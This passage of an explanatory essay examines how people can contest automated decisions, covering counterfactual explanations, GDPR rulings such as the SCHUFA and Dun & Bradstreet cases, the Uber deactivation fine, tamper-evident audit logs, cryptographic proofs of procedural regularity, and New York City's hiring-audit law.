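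Finding and suppressing patterns inside a model could, in principle, answer some questions that other methods can't. If a lender says that its model ignores ethnicity, an investigator could look for a pattern that tracks ethnicity, suppress it, and run a refused application again. A change in the decision would be good evidence against the lender's claim. If the decision stayed the same, that would be weaker evidence for the claim, since the model might represent ethnicity in another way that the investigator missed.

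Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who do interpretability research themselves, acknowledge in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much of it has had little practical effect. Developers have used it to edit particular facts in a model without retraining it, and Anthropic examined Claude's internal activity as part of a safety audit. But many studies use small models and artificial tasks, or look only at how a model chooses the next piece of text, while a decision about a loan or a patient may follow thousands of such choices.

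Even a correct finding may be expressed in terms that its audience can't use. Orgad and colleagues give the example of learning that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which is little help to a developer trying to fix a fault. Similarly, a radiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features of the scan can't learn that from a list of influential pixels. Orgad and colleagues describe translating internal signals into meaningful concepts as a critical bottleneck. For now, these methods can sometimes show that one factor influenced an output, but they can't give a complete list of the reasons for a decision in words that the person affected would understand.

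Most of the methods also need direct access to the model's weights, which the developers of many of the most capable models keep secret. A hospital that rents such a model couldn't carry out the investigation even with the expertise. It would have to ask the developer to investigate its own product.

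## Can the affected person challenge the decision?

The refused loan applicant in the earlier example had one missed payment on file, and the lender could truthfully tell her that an income of 32,500 would have been enough. Now suppose she never missed a payment and the record belongs to someone with a similar name. Her score should have been 12, not 9, and the lender should have approved her. The lender's statement about her income still describes the model accurately, but it leads her to look for a better-paid job when she has good grounds to demand that the lender reverse its decision.

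### Three purposes of explanation

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates three purposes an explanation can serve: justification, recourse and contestability.

Justification, in their sense, concerns whether an institution should use a model at all. (Muralidharan and colleagues used the word for an argument that one particular decision is correct.) The evidence for it covers everyone the model scores. It includes the model's track record, its performance for different groups, and whether it predicts the right quantity, since a model that predicts health costs may be a poor guide to health needs. Ordinary applicants can't assess this evidence, so experts have to, and the developer and deployer bear the burden of proof.

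Recourse is the affected person's ability to change their situation so that a future decision is in their favour. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. The advice has to concern something she can change, so it can't depend on her being younger. Changing one fact can also change others that the advice ignores. An applicant who takes a better-paid job in another city no longer has ten years at the same address, which may count against her.

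Contestability is the affected person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it revoked. Huang and Grote count a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure as revocation. In their account, the person initially needs only enough information to show a serious possibility of error, rather than to prove her case. The institution then has to look again.

Advice about recourse assumes that the applicant and the lender are cooperating, because the applicant accepts the refusal as sound and asks what to do next. When she contests a decision, she suspects a mistake, and the lender may prefer not to find one because it could lose customers' trust or have to pay compensation. She also has to find the error herself. Huang and Grote consider only fully automated decisions for simplicity. If a loan officer had the final say, the applicant would also need to know how the officer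 interpreted the score.

### Errors that a counterfactual can hide

In Huang and Grote's simplest case, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. The recorded ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or an old record. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can work out her own and see the mistake. If it instead tells her about a different change that would also have got her approved, she will probably never find the mistake.

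Likewise, the loan model's statement about income would expose any mistake about income that had changed the result, because an applicant who really earned 32,500 or more would notice it. The statement can't expose a mistake about missed payments, because it doesn't mention them. The developer's choice of distance measure determines whether the program reports income or missed payments, regardless of which record is more likely to be wrong.

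A much cheaper remedy is to show applicants the data on file and ask whether it is correct. This would certainly catch a payment wrongly recorded as missed, but few people could spot a mistake in a ratio calculated from several accounts. Huang and Grote therefore go too far when they say it guarantees that any error will come to light.

Discrimination is harder to detect. Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers turned him down after personality tests. He had bipolar disorder, and the resulting lawsuit alleged that the tests screened out people with certain mental health conditions. He needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. Even then, he would have had to show that his illness explained the score and had little to do with the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support his case. An applicant who knew the same thing about their score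 but had no such reports would have had a weaker case.

An employer can also choose which counterfactual to disclose. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and he would also have been hired if he were white. By the employer's measure, the extra year is the smaller change, so a program would report that one. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, however the employer measures the size of a change. They borrow the term "explanation hacking" for giving people only the explanations that suit the decision-maker. A single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both recourse and contestability, because recourse needs facts a person can change, and discrimination complaints usually concern facts they can't.

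Checking one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but would have accepted as a white man. With k characteristics that each take two values, there are 2ᵏ − 1 changes to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. A computer can run 1,023 cases quickly, so the harder part may be getting the employer to run them and report the results. A model with no field for race can't be tested for racial discrimination this way, even if it uses postcodes as a substitute.

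The third kind of error is applying a pattern that holds for most people to someone it doesn't fit. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Here the counterfactual helps because he can use it to identify which assumption to challenge, but only if he knows about iron, anaemia and his own disease. The hospital can't easily pick out the right counterfactual for him, because if it knew where its model was wrong, it would probably have fixed the model.

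### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose that affected people should be able to ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The loan applicant could ask what would have happened if she had missed no payments, learn that the lender would have approved her, and demand a review. The lender would no longer decide which counterfactual she sees, and she could base her questions on things only she knows.

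The proposed limit on questions is meant to stop people from reconstructing the model or inferring private information about others. If the lender returned full scores, three well-chosen questions would reveal both weights in the loan model. Yes-or-no answers would reveal less, and a realistic model would take far more questions to reconstruct, but a competitor could pool the answers given to many applicants. A tight limit protects the lender's secrets and other people's privacy, but it also makes the applicant less likely to find the error in her case.

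Many people also wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. A good doctor asks the right questions, and Huang and Grote, following Vredenburgh, suggest that case workers could do the same for people contesting decisions. A case worker who knew the model, the law and the history of earlier disputes might have told Behm to ask about the personality test.

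Helping people challenge decisions would be expensive, partly because of case workers' wages, and would have other drawbacks. People who learn how a model works can game it, for example by borrowing money for a week to raise their bank balance. Wealthier people can do this more easily, so gaming could widen existing inequalities. Companies would also have to disclose things they now treat as trade secrets. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is tolerable.

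Their distinction suggests a way to reduce it. Nobody can game a model by changing their age, and correcting a false record isn't gaming. A lender could allow questions about protected characteristics and disputed records more freely than questions about bank balances. Behm's case would fall in between, since applicants can practise for a personality test. Showing people their files would make most questions about plain data mistakes unnecessary.

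### Rights under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the main source of rights over automated decisions in the European Union. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), reproduces the relevant provisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

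Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who asks must be told whether such decision-making is taking place and be given "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her personal data. For the applicant with the false record, this copy could be more useful than an account of the logic, if she thinks to ask for it.

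The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no right by itself. For years, academics disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

Two cases about credit scores have settled much of this question. In the first, a bank refused a man credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, he asked the agency to explain the logic behind the score and to erase his data. SCHUFA had only supplied the score, and the bank had refused the credit. But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that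 a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Otherwise, an applicant might have had nobody to ask. The bank could have said it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency could have said it made no lending decisions. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, another consequence is that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if the person never invokes it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to decide whether the score had been decisive in this case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for it. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

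### A ten-euro phone contract

In the second case, a phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, adds that her credit score was in fact good.

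The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to her. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found this information insufficient. That decision became final, but the agency provided nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the agency had done enough. CK sued again.

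The Vienna court then asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the answers.

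According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the European judges instead held that the company must explain how it actually reached the result, clearly enough for the person to see which facts about her it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Thomas Helbing notes that a full description of every step is not enough either.

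A lender with the simple loan model could meet this standard with a short letter listing the two facts it used, the points it gave for each, and the score the applicant needed. She would see the false record immediately. If the lender used a large neural network instead, there may be no letter that short that is both true and useful.

The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far the result would have changed with different data, which is a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote's work shows the risk of this advice if a lender treats such an explanation as sufficient. But a letter that mentioned only income would probably not satisfy the ruling, because it would not tell the applicant that the lender had also used her payment record.

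The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to personal data if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The person may still never see the formula, but the company can't withhold it simply by calling it secret, which was enough to keep the formula from the defendant in the Loomis case.

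### Newer laws

Several newer laws also let people question automated decisions, but they differ in how much a machine must contribute to a decision before the rights apply. The table draws on SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) for the two newer EU laws, Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) for the American states, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) for the UK.

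| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The decision is solely automated, which can include a score a lender draws strongly on | Information about the logic; in contract and consent cases, human intervention and a chance to contest | 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, human intervention, and a review of the assessment and the decision | 20 November 2026 |
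| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer decides on the basis of output from a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Uncertain |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | An automated decision relies on the organisation's "legitimate interests" | Information, a way to contest the decision, and human review | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | An account of its role, access to certain data, correction, and human review | 1 January 2027 |
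| California's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | An opt-out, with exceptions such as where a human appeal is available | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |

The Consumer Credit Directive closes a gap for borrowers. A lender might escape Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee make a real decision after seeing the score. The lender would still be subject to the directive, which applies whenever automated processing is "involved", as the legal scholar Łukasz Górski points out in a paper that SmarterArticles describes.

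Besides credit, Article 86 of the AI Act covers recruitment, decisions at work, and life and health insurance, among other areas. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's amendments that year postponed the main duties for AI systems in these areas to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500, but it is unclear whether Article 86 was postponed too. It is in a separate chapter, so postponing the duties does not automatically postpone the right it grants. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and a company could argue that the right has no effect until the classification rules apply.

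Colorado's law is the most directly useful to someone with a false record. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the technology's role in plain language, and the person can ask to correct inaccurate data. The right to human review and reconsideration is weaker because it applies only to the extent "commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that reviewing a refusal for a small loan costs more than the loan would earn, and people refused small loans are often those who most need the money.

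The state also can't enforce the law yet. Colorado enacted it in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI Act that was being challenged in federal court. A court order from April 2026 bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs before the judge rules on a request to block enforcement, or within 14 days after that ruling. The plaintiff doesn't have to make the request until Colorado finishes its detailed regulations.

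California's rules cover decisions in which technology has replaced human judgement, so a recruiter who weighs a score among other evidence may fall outside them but inside Colorado's. UK law, unlike EU law, allows a company to automate a significant decision on the basis that it has a legitimate interest in doing so, though Mills & Reeve stress that this is lawful only with safeguards.

### Whether technical explanations are enough

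Two papers from 2026 question whether the methods companies use can satisfy these rights. SmarterArticles reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. Górski reportedly goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The same article describes research from Germany concluding that, for mathematical reasons, a person cannot use the most popular methods to find out whether the decision about her was wrong.

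In the loan example, the −1.5 points that SHAP attributes to the missed payment are faithful to the calculation, even though the missed payment never happened. LIME and counterfactual searches also start from the lender's records, and none of these methods checks whether those records are accurate.

Imperfect explanations can still help someone challenge a decision. A list of SHAP values that included the missed payment would have alerted the applicant, who has information the method lacks. The criticism is stronger against a lender that treats sending an explanation as the end of its duty. Even a rough explanation may be enough to trigger a review if the applicant can see every fact that counted and has somebody to complain to. A letter with one counterfactual and no contact address won't help her much, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful.

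### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerns Uber drivers who, according to the Dutch data protection authority, did not know that software had made the decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings in Europe and automatically deactivated some accounts. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, and low ratings could too. The authority found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

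Uber's software treated unnecessary detours as a sign of fraud, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also flagged drivers who seemed to accept trips without intending to complete them. An innocent driver might have given a simple explanation, such as a closed road, if anyone had asked him before cutting off his income.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. In August 2026 it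 fined Uber another €824,990,000.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the authority's two main reasons. Uber had made fully automated decisions with serious effects on drivers, which Article 22 prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about these decisions. This lack of information made the decisions harder to challenge. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) points out that drivers can't meaningfully contest a decision if they don't know a machine made it.

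Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. Her conclusion is close to Dickson's, but she did not base it on the software's error rate. Uber would have broken the same rule even if every driver it suspected had been guilty.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that, contrary to the authority's finding, it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that it ended the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Uber said its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

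Uber argues that few drivers were affected, saying it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The fine also depends partly on the company's size. PPC Land reports that European regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and that this fine was about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion. A penalty based only on the drivers' lost earnings might have been too small to matter to Uber.

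By 8 October 2026, no court had made a final decision on the appeal. Large privacy fines are often reduced or annulled. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that nearly 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge.

Even if Uber pays in full, the fine won't compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them obtain data about Uber's decisions, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action to seek compensation. An individual challenge can achieve more for the person who brings it. In April 2021, *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (Butler, 2021) reported that an Amsterdam court had told the company to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver. The drivers, backed by a trade union and a campaign group, argued that mistaken information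 from Uber's technology had led to false accusations of fraud.

Article 22, the rule that Uber broke, may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it. PPC Land notes that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text.

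### How many mistakes do challenges correct?

There seem to be no published figures on how often people who contest automated decisions succeed, but surveys suggest that many never try. PPC Land reports that in research the Dutch authority published in April 2026, almost 40 percent of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision about them.

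A success rate would also be easy to misread. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people and, as in the Dutch survey, about 600 of them know they can ask for a human review. If a quarter of those 600 ask, and the lender corrects two-thirds of their cases, 100 people get their loans. The lender could report that it corrected two-thirds of the wrongful refusals that people challenged, even though 900 of its 1,000 mistakes remained. A low success rate would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the model was accurate or that the reviewers rarely disagreed with it.

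People who complain are also unlikely to be typical of those the lender has wronged. They are more likely to know the law, to have time, and to have been given a reason they could recognise as false. To estimate how many mistakes went uncontested, the lender would have to re-examine a random sample of all its refusals.

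## What can records and audits establish?

A lender can re-examine a sample of its old refusals only if it kept enough information to reconstruct them. An outsider needs the same information, called an audit trail, to check whether the lender's account of a refusal is true.

### What to keep

Suppose the applicant whose file contained somebody else's missed payment complains a year after the lender refused her. An investigator could work out what went wrong from the following six entries.

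| Entry | In her case | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income of 30,000, one missed payment | Which facts the model used |
| Data source | A credit agency's file, downloaded on 3 March | Who supplied the false record |
| Model version and settings | Version 2.3, with weights of 0.4 and −3 | Whether the same calculation gives the same score again |
| Output | A score of 9 | Whether anyone changed the score later |
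| Threshold | 10 | Whether the lender used the same cut-off for everyone |
| What the human saw and did | An officer saw only the score and confirmed the refusal in 20 seconds | Whether anyone had a real chance to catch the mistake |

Each gap in the records leaves a question unanswered. If they don't show where the data came from, for example, the lender can correct her file but can't tell whether its own clerk made the mistake or the agency confused two people. If the agency did, other lenders will receive the same false record.

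More complex systems need longer records. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot observe that companies often log little beyond what they send to an outside AI service and what comes back. The log may omit the model version, the instructions to the model, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds, and any later processing of the result. A supplier may also update or replace its model, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. If nobody recorded the change, it can be impossible to say which configuration produced a disputed decision.

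A full audit trail will show that a neural network turned certain facts about an applicant into a score of 9, but not why those facts led to that score. This is a serious limitation if the fault is in the model itself. But many harmful mistakes happen outside it, such as a false record, an outdated version or a changed cut-off, and the trail can expose these even if nobody understands the network. An investigator with the saved model can also run counterfactual tests on it.

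### When the evidence belongs to someone else

In the loan example, one organisation holds all six entries, which Jankov and Piernot think is unusual. An automated decision typically comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, controlled by several organisations. An employer may rent a screening tool from a vendor, which builds it on another company's language model and runs it on a third company's computers. EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation has to answer for the decision, but that organisation often lacks the technical evidence to explain it.

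A rejected candidate could then face the problem that the SCHUFA ruling addressed for credit scores, because the employer that must explain the decision knows only the score. The employer can avoid this by demanding access to the vendor's records before signing the contract. But a small employer may have little bargaining power against a large vendor, and the vendor may have no right to see its own suppliers' records.

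Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed tracking data from a decision's inputs to its later effects on other systems. That would help with a false credit record, which can spread from one lender's refusal into other companies' files. Tracking is harder when several AI agents divide the work. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then contains the complete decision, because each agent holds part of the evidence. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for a separate entry each time one agent hands work to another.

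### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events, and Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months (*Right to History*, 2026). Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their systems and keep logs, and Article 72 covers monitoring after a system goes on the market. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, to 2 December 2027 (*SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

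A company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would have none left to show an applicant who complained after a year. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends that companies also document each model version and the history of its data, and adopt a policy on when to delete records.

A company could also comply with the logging rule and still have a useless log. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) contrasts Article 12 with Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. A log entry that reads "case 1041, score 9, confirmed by officer 17" could satisfy part of the recording duty, but it wouldn't show whether the officer had enough information to disagree.

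### Making alterations visible

A log is an ordinary computer file, and whoever controls it can usually rewrite it. A lender facing a lawsuit, for example, might be tempted to change some entries. Kroll and colleagues warn in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that a rewritten log can show events that never happened.

One protection is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces a string of 256 bits, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different string. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint:

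hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ∥ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. *Mandato* (2026) uses essentially this formula to log the actions of AI agents.

In a toy version, the log contains three scores, 9, 12 and 16. The function computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by seven, adding the new score and keeping the last two digits, starting from zero. The fingerprints are 9, 75 and 41. If someone later changes the first score to 12, all three fingerprints change, to 12, 96 and 88. With this toy function, a cheat could easily adjust another score to bring the last fingerprint back to 41, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

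However, a lender that controls the whole log can change an old entry and recalculate every later fingerprint to make the chain consistent again. To guard against this, the lender has to regularly lodge the latest fingerprint with an outsider. If a regulator holds the number 41 and the lender's log now produces 88 for the same entry, somebody has altered the log. The regulator doesn't need to see the log until there is a dispute. *Mandato* suggests using timestamps from officially recognised providers, because EU law then presumes the record is intact.

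A log's reference fingerprint should be kept outside the system that holds the log. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, a memory system for AI agents, keeps both on the same computer, so an intruder who took over the computer could change both. Its documentation accordingly describes the fingerprint as an aid rather than a remote source of trust. Without a reference fingerprint, someone can cut off the end of the log undetected. *PerceptFence* (2026), a filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, has a chained log whose built-in check accepts an empty list, or one with its last entries missing, because whatever remains is still a valid chain.

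If the lender lodges a fingerprint of the log every night, it can prove that nobody has altered the entries since then, but not that they were true. If the Post Office had kept Horizon's accounts in a hash chain, the chain would have preserved the false shortfalls. A chain also doesn't show that the lender recorded every decision, because a decision that the lender never logged leaves no gap. The lender could partly solve this by printing each entry's fingerprint in the letter to the applicant. If a regulator then couldn't find that fingerprint in the log, the applicant would have evidence that her entry was missing.

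### Proving that a secret rule was followed

An applicant may also want to know whether the lender applied the same rule to her as to everyone else. The simplest way to show this is to publish the rule, but the lender may want to keep it secret, and publishing it may not be enough. A post on LSE Blogs gives the example of a lottery whose result depended on the computer's state at the time. No reviewer could recreate that state, so even the full code would not confirm that the right person had won.

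Kroll and colleagues set out to prove procedural regularity, their term for the principle that each person should know that the same procedure applied to her as to others and that nobody designed it to disadvantage her in particular. Their method uses two cryptographic tools that *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes as basic building blocks for checking AI systems.

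A cryptographic commitment lets a lender fix its formula without revealing it. The lender joins the formula to a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. Nobody can read the formula from the hash, but if the lender later switches to another formula, the new one won't match the published hash. Without the random number, someone could guess likely formulas, hash each one and look for a match.

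A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to a friend and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know which is red. A lender's proof would do the same with much more complicated mathematics.

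For the loan model, the method could work as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its formula and cut-off.
2. When it refuses an applicant, it tells her which facts it used.
3. It sends her a proof that the committed formula, applied to those facts, gives a refusal.
4. She checks the proof with software from someone other than the lender.
5. If there is a dispute, the lender opens the commitment for a court or regulator, which can read the formula and confirm that it matches the published fingerprint.

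The applicant never learns the weights, but she knows the lender chose them before it knew who she was.

Randomness provides another way to cheat. Kroll and colleagues consider a decision that depends on a coin weighted to land heads 99 times out of 100. An official who wants tails can keep running the program until it comes up, then report only that run. Nobody could show that the result was improper, because tails was always possible. A computer can try thousands of runs in minutes. The same method would work with a language model that gives varying answers about a job candidate. A deployer can rule it out by fixing the random numbers in advance, using a source it can't control or predict.

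The method proves that the lender followed its rule, but not that the rule was good. A formula that penalised everyone from one neighbourhood would pass as long as the lender applied it consistently, so somebody with authority still has to read the rule and judge it. An abstract of a talk on the same research, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, presents the proofs as evidence for political, legal or social oversight rather than a replacement for it. Generating such a proof also takes far more computation than running the model, which is manageable for a weighted sum but may be impractical for a large neural network.

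### Records and privacy

A complete audit trail could harm the people it is supposed to protect, because it contains their incomes, debts, illnesses and failed applications, which thieves or curious employees might see. EU data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

To reduce the danger, *Mandato* can log a commitment to a sensitive value instead of the value itself, so the operator can reveal the value in a dispute without storing everyone's data in the log. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a record-keeping system that lets the public check secret records against secret rules. Nobody can backdate an entry, and the operator can account for the records it deletes.

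Someone still has to keep the original information. If the lender deletes an applicant's income, it can't rerun the decision, and the commitment is no help unless the applicant has kept the figure and its random number. Giving applicants their own copies would work for individual complaints, but not for an auditor who wants to compare 100,000 decisions. The lender could keep fuller records for a random sample, which would be enough to estimate error rates while exposing fewer people's data.

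### Testing from outside and from inside

An audit looks for faults in a system as a whole. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only submit cases and look at the results. In a white-box audit, she can also examine the code or the model's weights. Kroll and colleagues consider white-box testing more powerful because it lets the auditor run every test an outsider could and also see which tests are worth running.

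Suppose a tax agency's program singles out people with one combination of postcode, sex and birth month. With 1,000 postcodes, there are 24,000 combinations. An outside auditor who submits 1,000 random cases has about a 4 percent chance of including that combination. If she does, she will see an odd result but won't know what caused it. An auditor who can read the code may find the rule in minutes.

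Access to a system's internals helps less with a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a rule. Documents can then be more useful than the model. An auditor who reads how the developer chose the training data, what it tested and which problems it found will know where to look. US government agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that these agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Under this proposal, a sufficiently important change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies and require a new procedure.

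Caputo also wants courts to defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI. This would reward careful agencies and spare judges from assessing the technology themselves. It would also make audit quality much more important, since a claimant could lose her case because of a bad audit.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify applicants about the tools.

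The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The New York law requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't require any particular result.

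Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for both from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit report, although an industry report says that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often involves some automation.

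These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether this is the case, so two employers could use the same tool and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, or may not use such a tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

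The city has done little to find out more. It relies on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The responsible department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same documents. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

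The published results look good. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, since a rejected applicant could use the figures in a discrimination case. The daily fine for breaking the city's law is at most $1,500 per violation, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

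The calculation can also miss discrimination when it leaves out applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below 0.8 if the audits accounted for these applicants. In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, 50 of 140 women would have advanced, and their ratio would be 0.71 instead of 0.8.

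For tools that score applicants, the law requires audits to compare the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the audit would still report a ratio of 1.

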